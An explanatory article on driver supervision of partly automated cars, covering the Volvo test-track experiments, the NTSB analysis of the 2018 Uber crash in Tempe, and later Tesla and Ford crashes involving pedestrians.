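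Drivers who later crashed also tended to behave differently earlier in the drive. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, studied the complete drives of 54 participants and found three warning signs: low visual attention to the road ahead, a gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, and slowness to look back after a reminder. The first two may describe different people, one who keeps looking elsewhere and one who stares ahead without scanning. Low attention to the road was the most common sign, appearing in 70% of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm combining all three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but it was based on so few people that it needs testing on new drivers.

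### Why holding the wheel made no difference

Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but no such rule. All but two of the drivers with the rule had their hands on the wheel 13.5 seconds before reaching the object, but as a group they started steering no earlier than the others. The median driver started steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object with the rule and 1.6 seconds before without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

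Holding the wheel saves a driver the time it takes to reach for it, usually a fraction of a second. The drivers who crashed seem to have lost more time deciding whether to steer at all. A driver steering manually constantly makes small corrections in response to the road, but a supervising driver can rest their hands on a wheel that turns by itself. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers may need to apply some force to the wheel to stay involved.

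Because these groups were small, the results are compatible with a rule that cuts the crash rate by about 16 percentage points and also with one that raises it by 29. Holding the wheel may also be more useful when the steering goes wrong. In a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues, drivers responded better to a car drifting out of its lane if the system made them take the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to look. The hands-on-wheel rules in law and in cars on sale may therefore prevent some crashes, but the Volvo experiments provide no evidence that they would prevent this kind.

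### Blind to the object, or wrong about the car?

Victor and colleagues call the drivers' error an expectation mismatch, and compare it to two players who each leave a ball for the other to catch. An expectation mismatch differs from automation complacency because a driver can watch the road closely and still expect the wrong thing. Victor and colleagues mention inattentional blindness as another possible explanation, but think the drivers were more likely paying attention and predicted wrongly.

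All but one of the 76 drivers showed surprise, which Pipkorn takes as a possible sign that they were aware of the object. Drivers in the trained group showed surprise two seconds earlier for the balloon car than for the smaller garbage bag, but they did not start steering significantly earlier.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts when a prediction fails. An object's image grows as the car approaches it. For an object of width *W* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*, the angle it takes up in the driver's view widens at a rate of about *Wv*/*d*², so halving the distance makes the image grow four times as fast. Drivers who expect to brake themselves act when the growth becomes noticeable, but those who expect the car to brake accept more growth first, because the object would get closer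 for a moment even if the car were about to respond. By the time the image grows too fast to fit that expectation, there may be no room left to steer.

But some drivers who crashed may not have noticed the object at first. Ten of the 21 said they had not perceived it before the lead car swerved, and another was unsure, although all 11 had been looking towards it when it first came into view. The cause could be inattentional blindness or distance, since a 60-centimetre-wide bag 200 metres away looks only about a third as wide as the full moon. Victor and colleagues report these answers only for drivers who crashed, so it is unclear whether failing to notice the object early made a crash more likely.

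In the trained group, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Nearly everyone was looking at the road for the final two seconds, but by then the object was less than 40 metres away. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

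Both errors may have contributed to the same crash. A driver who trusts the car may look around more and notice the object later, then use up the remaining time waiting for the car to act. Inattentional blindness in the strict sense cannot explain why some drivers noticed the object in time and deliberately left the car to respond.

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) later used the same track, manoeuvre and balloon car, but changed the driver's role. None of the 48 drivers crashed. Fifteen drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 had a simulated self-driving car that they did not need to supervise, and could read or use a phone. The car asked them to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before it would have reached the object.

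These results show that the situation was well within human ability. None of the 15 drivers with cruise control crashed, even though they got no warning, compared with 8 of the 30 supervising drivers who had faced the balloon car. The difference is suggestive (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04), but the two groups took part in different experiments. It also doesn't prove that expectation was the cause, because steering both makes it clear to drivers that they are responsible for avoiding obstacles and keeps their attention on the road. A request to take over has the same two effects.

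A more decisive experiment would change only what drivers expect. Every driver could hear the same tone shortly before the object appeared, and half could also hear a message that the car would not avoid obstacles. If drivers fail to act because they expect the car to avoid the object, the message should make them steer earlier, whereas the tone should help both groups about equally if the problem is that they don't notice the object. Researchers could also stop some drives just after the early glimpse and ask drivers what they had seen and what they thought the car would do, before a crash could influence their answers.

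### Can training correct the expectation?

A driver's mental model is their idea of how the system works and what it will do next. The Volvo training tried to correct that model with better information, but it had little visible effect. Sixteen of the 60 trained drivers crashed (27%), compared with five of the 16 who had only read the manual (31%). Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust drivers built up during 30 minutes of smooth driving may have overridden what they had learned beforehand. Some drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car because it kept its lane and distance so steadily, though neither skill has much to do with detecting a bag in the road.

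Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested the effect of training more directly. The researchers, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its automated steering could run at high or low capability. They then gave 96 drivers training that matched the car's abilities, overstated them or understated them. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them at times to text or watch videos. Midway through the track session, either the car steered out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

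Neither training nor the car's capability had a detectable effect on how fast drivers responded to these surprises. But on public roads, drivers whose training had described a highly capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, even if their car's steering was poor. After a surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, although their ratings of trust did not change significantly.

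Some drivers in every group did not brake for the slow vehicle, although they were looking ahead. They said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Adaptive cruise control slowed their car, so waiting did no harm. The Volvo drivers may have waited for the same reason, but their car was not going to respond. A driver can hardly tell the two situations apart in the first second or so.

Drivers can also misjudge their own performance, and those who already feel fully aware have little reason to look harder. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and others at Macquarie University in Sydney. People using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than people who drove themselves did, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards. Some hazards were predictable, such as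 a vehicle with its indicators on, and others were surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. The longer distance could mean that drivers saw the pedestrian late, or that they saw the pedestrian and waited.

Nasser attributes the gap to inaccurate mental models and doubts that it is realistic to expect car buyers to take training. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* summarises a review in which the same group favours displays that continuously show what the system is doing and what it cannot do. Such a display might have helped the Volvo drivers if it had shown that the car had not detected the bag. A display that reveals a pedestrian the car has missed would be harder to design, because the car would have to detect its own error.

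### If the object were a person

A garbage bag is a poor substitute for a pedestrian because some drivers would knowingly run over a bag to avoid swerving. Some of those who hit it said that they were in a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. But drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the bag (8 of 30 compared with 13 of 46), so indifference to hitting a bag probably does not explain most of the crashes. The balloon car was also soft and did not look like a real car, so neither object shows what a driver would do if someone's life were at stake.

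Other features of the experiment may have made drivers more willing to wait. They worked for the company that built the car, a safety driver sat behind them, and the track was otherwise empty. Some were unsure whether the researchers wanted them to step in. Real owners have none of these reasons to hold back, but they may have built up trust over months of trouble-free driving rather than 30 minutes.

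The manoeuvre was realistic. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, notes that drivers often encounter vehicles swerving out of the lane to avoid something, but critical cases are rare enough to surprise them. Cars on sale at the time had difficulty handling such events. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans appears just as suddenly, and the driver may not get the early glimpse that the Volvo drivers had.

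A pedestrian is also narrower than a car. By the formula for image growth, a pedestrian half a metre wide would appear to widen as fast at about 32 metres as a car 1.8 metres wide does at 60 metres. Drivers do not rely on width alone, and a human figure is far more alarming than a bag, so many would probably react sooner than this suggests. But a driver who waits until the image is growing that fast would have less distance left in which to respond.

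Drivers also have more reason to expect a car to brake for a person than for a garbage bag. The Volvo training listed pedestrians among the things the system might not handle, but an owner may have watched their car stop for pedestrians dozens of times. The pedestrian might also stop or step back, which gives the driver another reason to wait.

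## Why did the test operator in Tempe miss the pedestrian?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was alone at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. She missed Herzberg because she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

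The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Uber intended the system to drive without help on mapped routes, which would make it Level 4, but expected it to make errors during testing. The company told operators to watch the road constantly, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

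The crash happened at 9:58 pm on North Mill Avenue, which had a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The road was dry and the street lights were working. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs told pedestrians not to cross there, although a decorative brick pattern on the central median looked like a path. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, and the NTSB thought this might explain why she walked in front of an approaching car.

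### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's record of what its sensors detected with footage of Vasquez's face from a camera inside the car. The times for her gaze are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
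| 4.2 | Changed back to a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changed to a bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changed to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
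| 1.2 | Changed to a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and held back its brakes | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when she steered | Began steering left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never predicted that she would cross the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its classification and past movements, but it discarded those movements whenever the classification changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a newly classified bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the lanes, but the system treated her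 as if she had just appeared each time it reclassified her.

The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could predict a crossing there only from the person's movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the system waited for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded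 an alert and slowed gently, without using its full permitted braking to reduce the force of the impact.

Even without the one-second wait, the system could not have stopped the car in time within its own limits. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at the permitted rate of increase, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Uber was relying on the operator to notice the danger without any help from the car.

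### What Vasquez was looking at

In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash, Vasquez spent almost 11 minutes (34%) looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

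About 15 minutes before the drive began, the cabin camera recorded the operator taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Streaming service records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, covering the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout.

Vasquez's explanations have varied. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Vasquez had reported that it was "like a flash" and that the sound of the collision was her first warning, according to Planetizen's *Tempe Police Chief* (2018). Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. But the tablet's records show she had not touched it for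 about 19 minutes.

A later account, *Death By Uber 1*, reports that the operator said she was only listening to the show and was looking at a different phone for work messages that her job required her to monitor. The article is the first of four critical pieces by Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness.

The streaming records confirm that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it, so her later account is possible, although it does not match what she told the NTSB. The difference matters for how harshly to judge her, but hardly for why she missed Herzberg, because in both accounts she was looking away from the road.

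So Vasquez missed Herzberg because she was looking away, like the driver reading a message on the shopping street. This was not inattentional blindness in the strict sense. It was not an expectation mismatch either, because there is no sign that she saw Herzberg in time and waited for the car to brake.

ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the operator told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". It might well have seemed that way to someone who looked up with a second left before the crash. FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* cites court records in which she also said she did not see Herzberg before the crash. But she began to steer about a second after looking up, which is a plausible time to react to something she had seen. The alert came less than a fifth of a second before she steered, probably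 too late to have prompted her. She may have noticed Herzberg at the last moment and not remembered it, or may have steered without being fully aware of why.

By the time the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 metres to stop under full braking, so she could not have stopped in time however quickly she reacted.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

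In the first days after the crash, Moir said the videos showed a collision that would have been difficult to avoid. But in June, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable" in a report, according to FenderBender's *Uber Driver Streaming Show Before Self-Driving Car Crash* (2018). The videos had made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in them only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably further.

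The distance a driver needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the time between noticing the hazard and braking, and *a* is the deceleration. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. Police tests at the site found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared, so braking alone takes about 21 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 51 metres in total, and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs about 71. At 44 mph, those drivers would have to notice Herzberg about 2.6 and 3.6 seconds before the car would reach her.

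The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the system detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 107 metres away. The car was still finishing a gentle bend, and drivers on a bend don't usually look outside their lane, so an attentive driver might have missed her at first. When the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, where a driver would normally look.

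From 74 metres, even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react could have stopped, with three metres to spare. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have noticed Herzberg more than a second after leaving the bend and still stopped.

The NTSB calculated that a driver had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection, which it summarised as two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time left before impact. But a car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds of braking than it does at full speed. Calculating from distances gives about 2.7 and 4.3 seconds, so a driver had slightly more time than the agency estimated.

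These calculations assume very hard braking. At 0.7 g, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would need about 77 metres to stop, slightly more than the distance available from the end of the bend. But a driver did not have to stop completely to avoid her. Green estimates that she was walking at about 1.9 metres per second, so she would have moved almost another metre across the car's path for each half-second that braking delayed it.

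Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, argues that Herzberg was much harder to see than the official calculations imply. His criticism of the police test is convincing. The police drove slowly towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. But the driver knew what to look for and where. Green also calculates that Herzberg reached the officer's position only 3.4 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 70 metres away.

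The police reduced the 194 metres to 44 to allow for drivers who were less observant and did not expect a pedestrian. From 44 metres, a driver would have to brake within 1.1 seconds to stop in time. The police assumed that reaction times would likely be between 0.6 and 1.25 seconds, so by their figures the slowest drivers would still have hit her, but at about 15 mph instead of 39.

Green applies the same reductions to the NTSB's 107 metres and gets 24 metres, which would give a driver little more than a second's warning. This result is less persuasive because he treats 107 metres as the furthest distance at which a driver could have seen Herzberg, but it was the car's distance from her when the system first detected her. He also considers the reductions unreliable, so his result is better as a criticism of the police method than as an estimate of how far away a driver would have noticed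 her.

Green's argument about visibility is stronger. Like any pedestrian on a collision course, Herzberg stayed at nearly the same angle from the road ahead, about six degrees to the left. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and the headlights pointed right, away from her. He thinks a pedestrian in this position becomes conspicuous only in the last half to three-quarters of a second before impact.

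Six degrees is a small angle, though, and drivers move their eyes, so someone scanning the road for over a second after the bend had a fair chance of looking directly at her. She was also under street lights, and her white shoes and the bicycle's wheels were the first things to appear on the video. An attentive driver would probably have avoided her or hit her at a much lower speed, but this is far from certain.

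In the overview of *Death By Uber 4*, Green writes that "some" normal drivers would have hit Herzberg, which seems right. He goes further in his conclusions, writing that "many or most" would have, and that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided her even if they were looking ahead. He infers that Vasquez's looking away made no difference to the outcome.

No experiment has reproduced the crash with attentive supervisors, so the stronger claims go beyond the evidence. In the Volvo experiments, most supervising drivers avoided an object that their car ignored. The object was stationary and directly ahead, so it was easier to notice than Herzberg, but the result still gives little support to the idea that almost nobody supervising a car can respond in time.

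Green also argues that Vasquez would have expected the car to prompt her to take over. He describes the car as Level 3, but Uber told its operators to step in without a prompt. An attentive operator might still have waited for the car to act, as some of the Volvo drivers did, because a system that had driven this road many times would probably have seemed able to handle a pedestrian.

### The safeguards Uber removed or did not use

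Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, checked the car's planned path and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. The company told investigators that this change let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the passenger seat and switched to working alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

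According to the NTSB, a second person might have helped by spotting the hazard, and their presence would have reminded the operator of her duties. The reminder seems more important in this case, because few people would watch a television show beside a colleague who was there to help test the car. It is less certain that a passenger would have spotted the hazard, because they would have had a laptop to look at and two people can each assume that the other is watching. Removing the passenger also gave the operator, who now had to log events on the tablet, a reason to look away from the road.

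Some people at Uber had worried that operators working alone would become bored and distracted, and had suggested random checks of the cabin video, according to Green, who draws on an article by the journalist Lauren Smiley in Wired. Days before the crash, at least one supervisor asked for the second person back after cars with one operator returned with damage.

Uber already had the cameras for these checks. Managers told investigators that they seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

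Reviewing the operator's earlier drives might have revealed any habit of looking down. More checks would also have shown how common the habit was among operators. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and 18 violations found through occasional checks do not show whether phone use was rare or widespread.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

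These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed the system could handle when responding to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The standard automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, whether or not Vasquez was looking.

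Uber had no safety department at the time, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to test with an operator on board. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited speeds to 25 mph (40 km/h). It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

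Pennsylvania drew a similar lesson about crews. In July 2018, it published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. By late 2019, every company testing there used two people. No study has measured how much a second person reduces the risk, so the case for two-person crews depends mainly on judgement and on the Tempe crash.

### Was inattention the cause or the result?

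The NTSB concluded that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

Green accepts almost all of the agency's analysis but thinks it contradicts this verdict. The NTSB said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had already completed the 11.2-mile route more than 70 times with the car driving itself, which is roughly 800 miles (1,300 kilometres) on the same streets. Green argues that nobody could stay attentive through this, and that the cause lies with Uber, which designed the job and had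 far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than an operator with a few seconds to act. He also considers Herzberg's decision to cross a major cause, because she could see the car's lights and could have waited.

He suspects that investigators gave Vasquez the main role because her failure came last, just before the impact. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure came just as late, and the probable cause includes neither. This criticism of the ranking is fair, but the agency did examine the software in detail, and it blamed Uber in its findings for not managing the system's known limits.

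Green also objects that "automation complacency" is circular because investigators infer it from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. That can happen, but here the cabin video separately shows that Vasquez looked away for a third of the trip, and it would have shown the same if nobody had crossed the road. An experimental car's record also seems far too weak to justify looking down for 26.5 seconds, especially as the system had disengaged earlier in the same trip and alerted her to take over, an alert she responded to in three seconds.

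The video cannot show why she looked away. A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because her account began streaming the show about three minutes before the car reached public roads, too early for her attention to have worn down. Complacency built up over earlier trips fits better. She may also have been bored by the job, or willing to break a rule that Uber rarely enforced.

Some operators' inattention was predictable, and Uber's own records showed that some were using their phones. That does not mean every operator would have streamed a show while working, because putting one on before setting off is a choice, while mind-wandering after an hour of monotony is hard to prevent. Green's argument is a strong case against relying on one unsupervised person, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that Vasquez could not have behaved differently. The best test of that claim would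 be footage of other operators on the same route. If most of them looked down nearly as often as she did, the job would explain much more of her behaviour than anything particular to her.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought the company had been complacent too. In a separate statement, he wrote that Uber had dropped the second person because testing was going so well. Managers, like operators, can mistake a run of uneventful trips for proof that a safeguard is unnecessary.

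### The criminal case

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In a separate criminal case, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. Uber faced no criminal charges.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15 reported that, under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have avoided hitting Herzberg.

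## What do pedestrian crashes involving cars on sale show?

None of the three pedestrian crashes described here, all involving cars on sale to the public, is a clear case of inattentional blindness. In the two crashes with the most detailed public records, one driver was reaching for a phone and the other was probably looking at one. The third, in Arizona, happened in blinding sun, and it is not publicly known where the driver was looking. Investigators rarely have footage of the driver in such crashes, whereas in Tempe they could time the operator's glances because Uber had a camera pointed at her.

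### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom described the crash in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). He then dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The two had been standing beside the Tahoe, according to Claims Journal (2026). Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

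McGee's car checked his attention only through his hands on the wheel, so no camera recorded his eyes. But he told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). At 62 mph, a driver covers that distance in 11 seconds and, on the assumptions used for the shopping street, needs about 97 metres to stop. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) described him as holding the wheel with one hand and searching for the phone with the other, with his foot still on the accelerator.

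The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The only later alert on record, also visual, appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched off. McGee was looking at the floor at that moment, and the car was about 46 metres away, too close to stop even if he had braked at once.

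McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning the car. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

Some of the Volvo drivers saw the object on the test track and waited for the car to brake. McGee did not do this with the Tahoe, but a wrong expectation may have affected his earlier decision to look for the phone. He testified that he thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car, although he also knew that it would not stop for signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. A driver who believes the car will stop for obstacles has less reason to leave a phone on the floor.

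Experts for the victims' side conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot.

### Sun glare in Arizona

In November 2023, sun glare led to a collision between cars on a highway in Arizona. Johna Story, 71, got out of her car to guide other drivers past the wreckage. A Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed and killed her, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The car was using Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that requires constant supervision despite its name.

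Her death was one of four crashes in poor visibility that led NHTSA to open an inquiry in October 2024. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry, lists nine crashes. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla began work on that update in June 2024, the day after it reported Story's death to NHTSA.

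In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, and investigators will examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

These documents concern the car's software and do not show where the driver was looking, where the driver's hands were, or when the car gave any warning before Story's death. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, but the case settled in 2026, so that evidence will not be presented at a trial.

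The driver may have been watching the road and unable to see her, because glare that blinds a camera can blind a person too. Supervision protects pedestrians less when the same conditions impair both the car and the driver. Suppose a car fails to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000, and its driver misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen together for one pedestrian in 100,000. But suppose 1% of encounters happen in glare, where the car fails one time in 20 and the driver one time in five. Then both fail in glare for one pedestrian in 10,000, ten times as many, even if the average failure rates of the car and driver are unchanged.

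### Eyes forward in Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into another. One car had apparently broken down, and its driver was standing outside. The other driver had stopped to help and was getting out. Both men died. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways. It was travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

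BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's gaze, and it recorded this driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark object that resembles a phone. Her forearms were resting on the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held above the wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

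The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone. It also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Without the photograph, the gaze record would have made the crash seem much more like a case of looking without seeing.

She had received one warning to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. If no traffic blocked the view, the stopped cars would have been visible from at least 160 metres away, which would have given her about five seconds at 72 mph. But another car just ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them for part of that time. A driver needs about 124 metres to stop from 72 mph, but only 60 from 45 mph.

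Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control did not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. The car's automatic braking for pedestrians worked only up to 50 mph. A driver who has often felt the car slow for moving traffic could easily assume that it would also slow for a stopped car or a person beside one.

Another BlueCruise crash, eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, killed a man in his stopped car rather than a pedestrian, but it produced a more useful record of the driver's glances. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the centre screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds. The car had warned him twice to look ahead, 29 and 8 seconds before impact.

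The road was straight and lit, and the stopped car was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. His last glances were about as short as the clips in the dashcam experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues, where people often missed rare hazards. He may well have looked towards the stopped car without recognising the danger, though mainly because he kept looking away.

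### A mistaken first report in Katy

Early reports can also be wrong about whether the automation was driving. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police he had been using the car's automated driving technology. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature but said the technology's role was unclear.

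In July, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The crash is therefore poor evidence about how well people supervise automation.

Automation can still play a role in a crash when the driver is pressing the accelerator. McGee was pressing his too, but lightly enough that Autopilot kept steering. Investigators need the car's data to tell these situations apart, because a driver's statement or a headline is not enough.

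### Why crashes cannot give a miss rate

Crash reports cannot show how often drivers miss the pedestrians that a partially automated car fails to respond to. The reports include some of the misses, but nobody counts the pedestrians whom drivers save, because a driver who brakes in time has no crash to report. Five misses would lead to the same crash reports whether drivers had saved 45 other pedestrians (a miss rate of one in ten) or 4,995 (one in 1,000).

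The crash count is unreliable too. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the incident. These include any crash that kills someone or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35.

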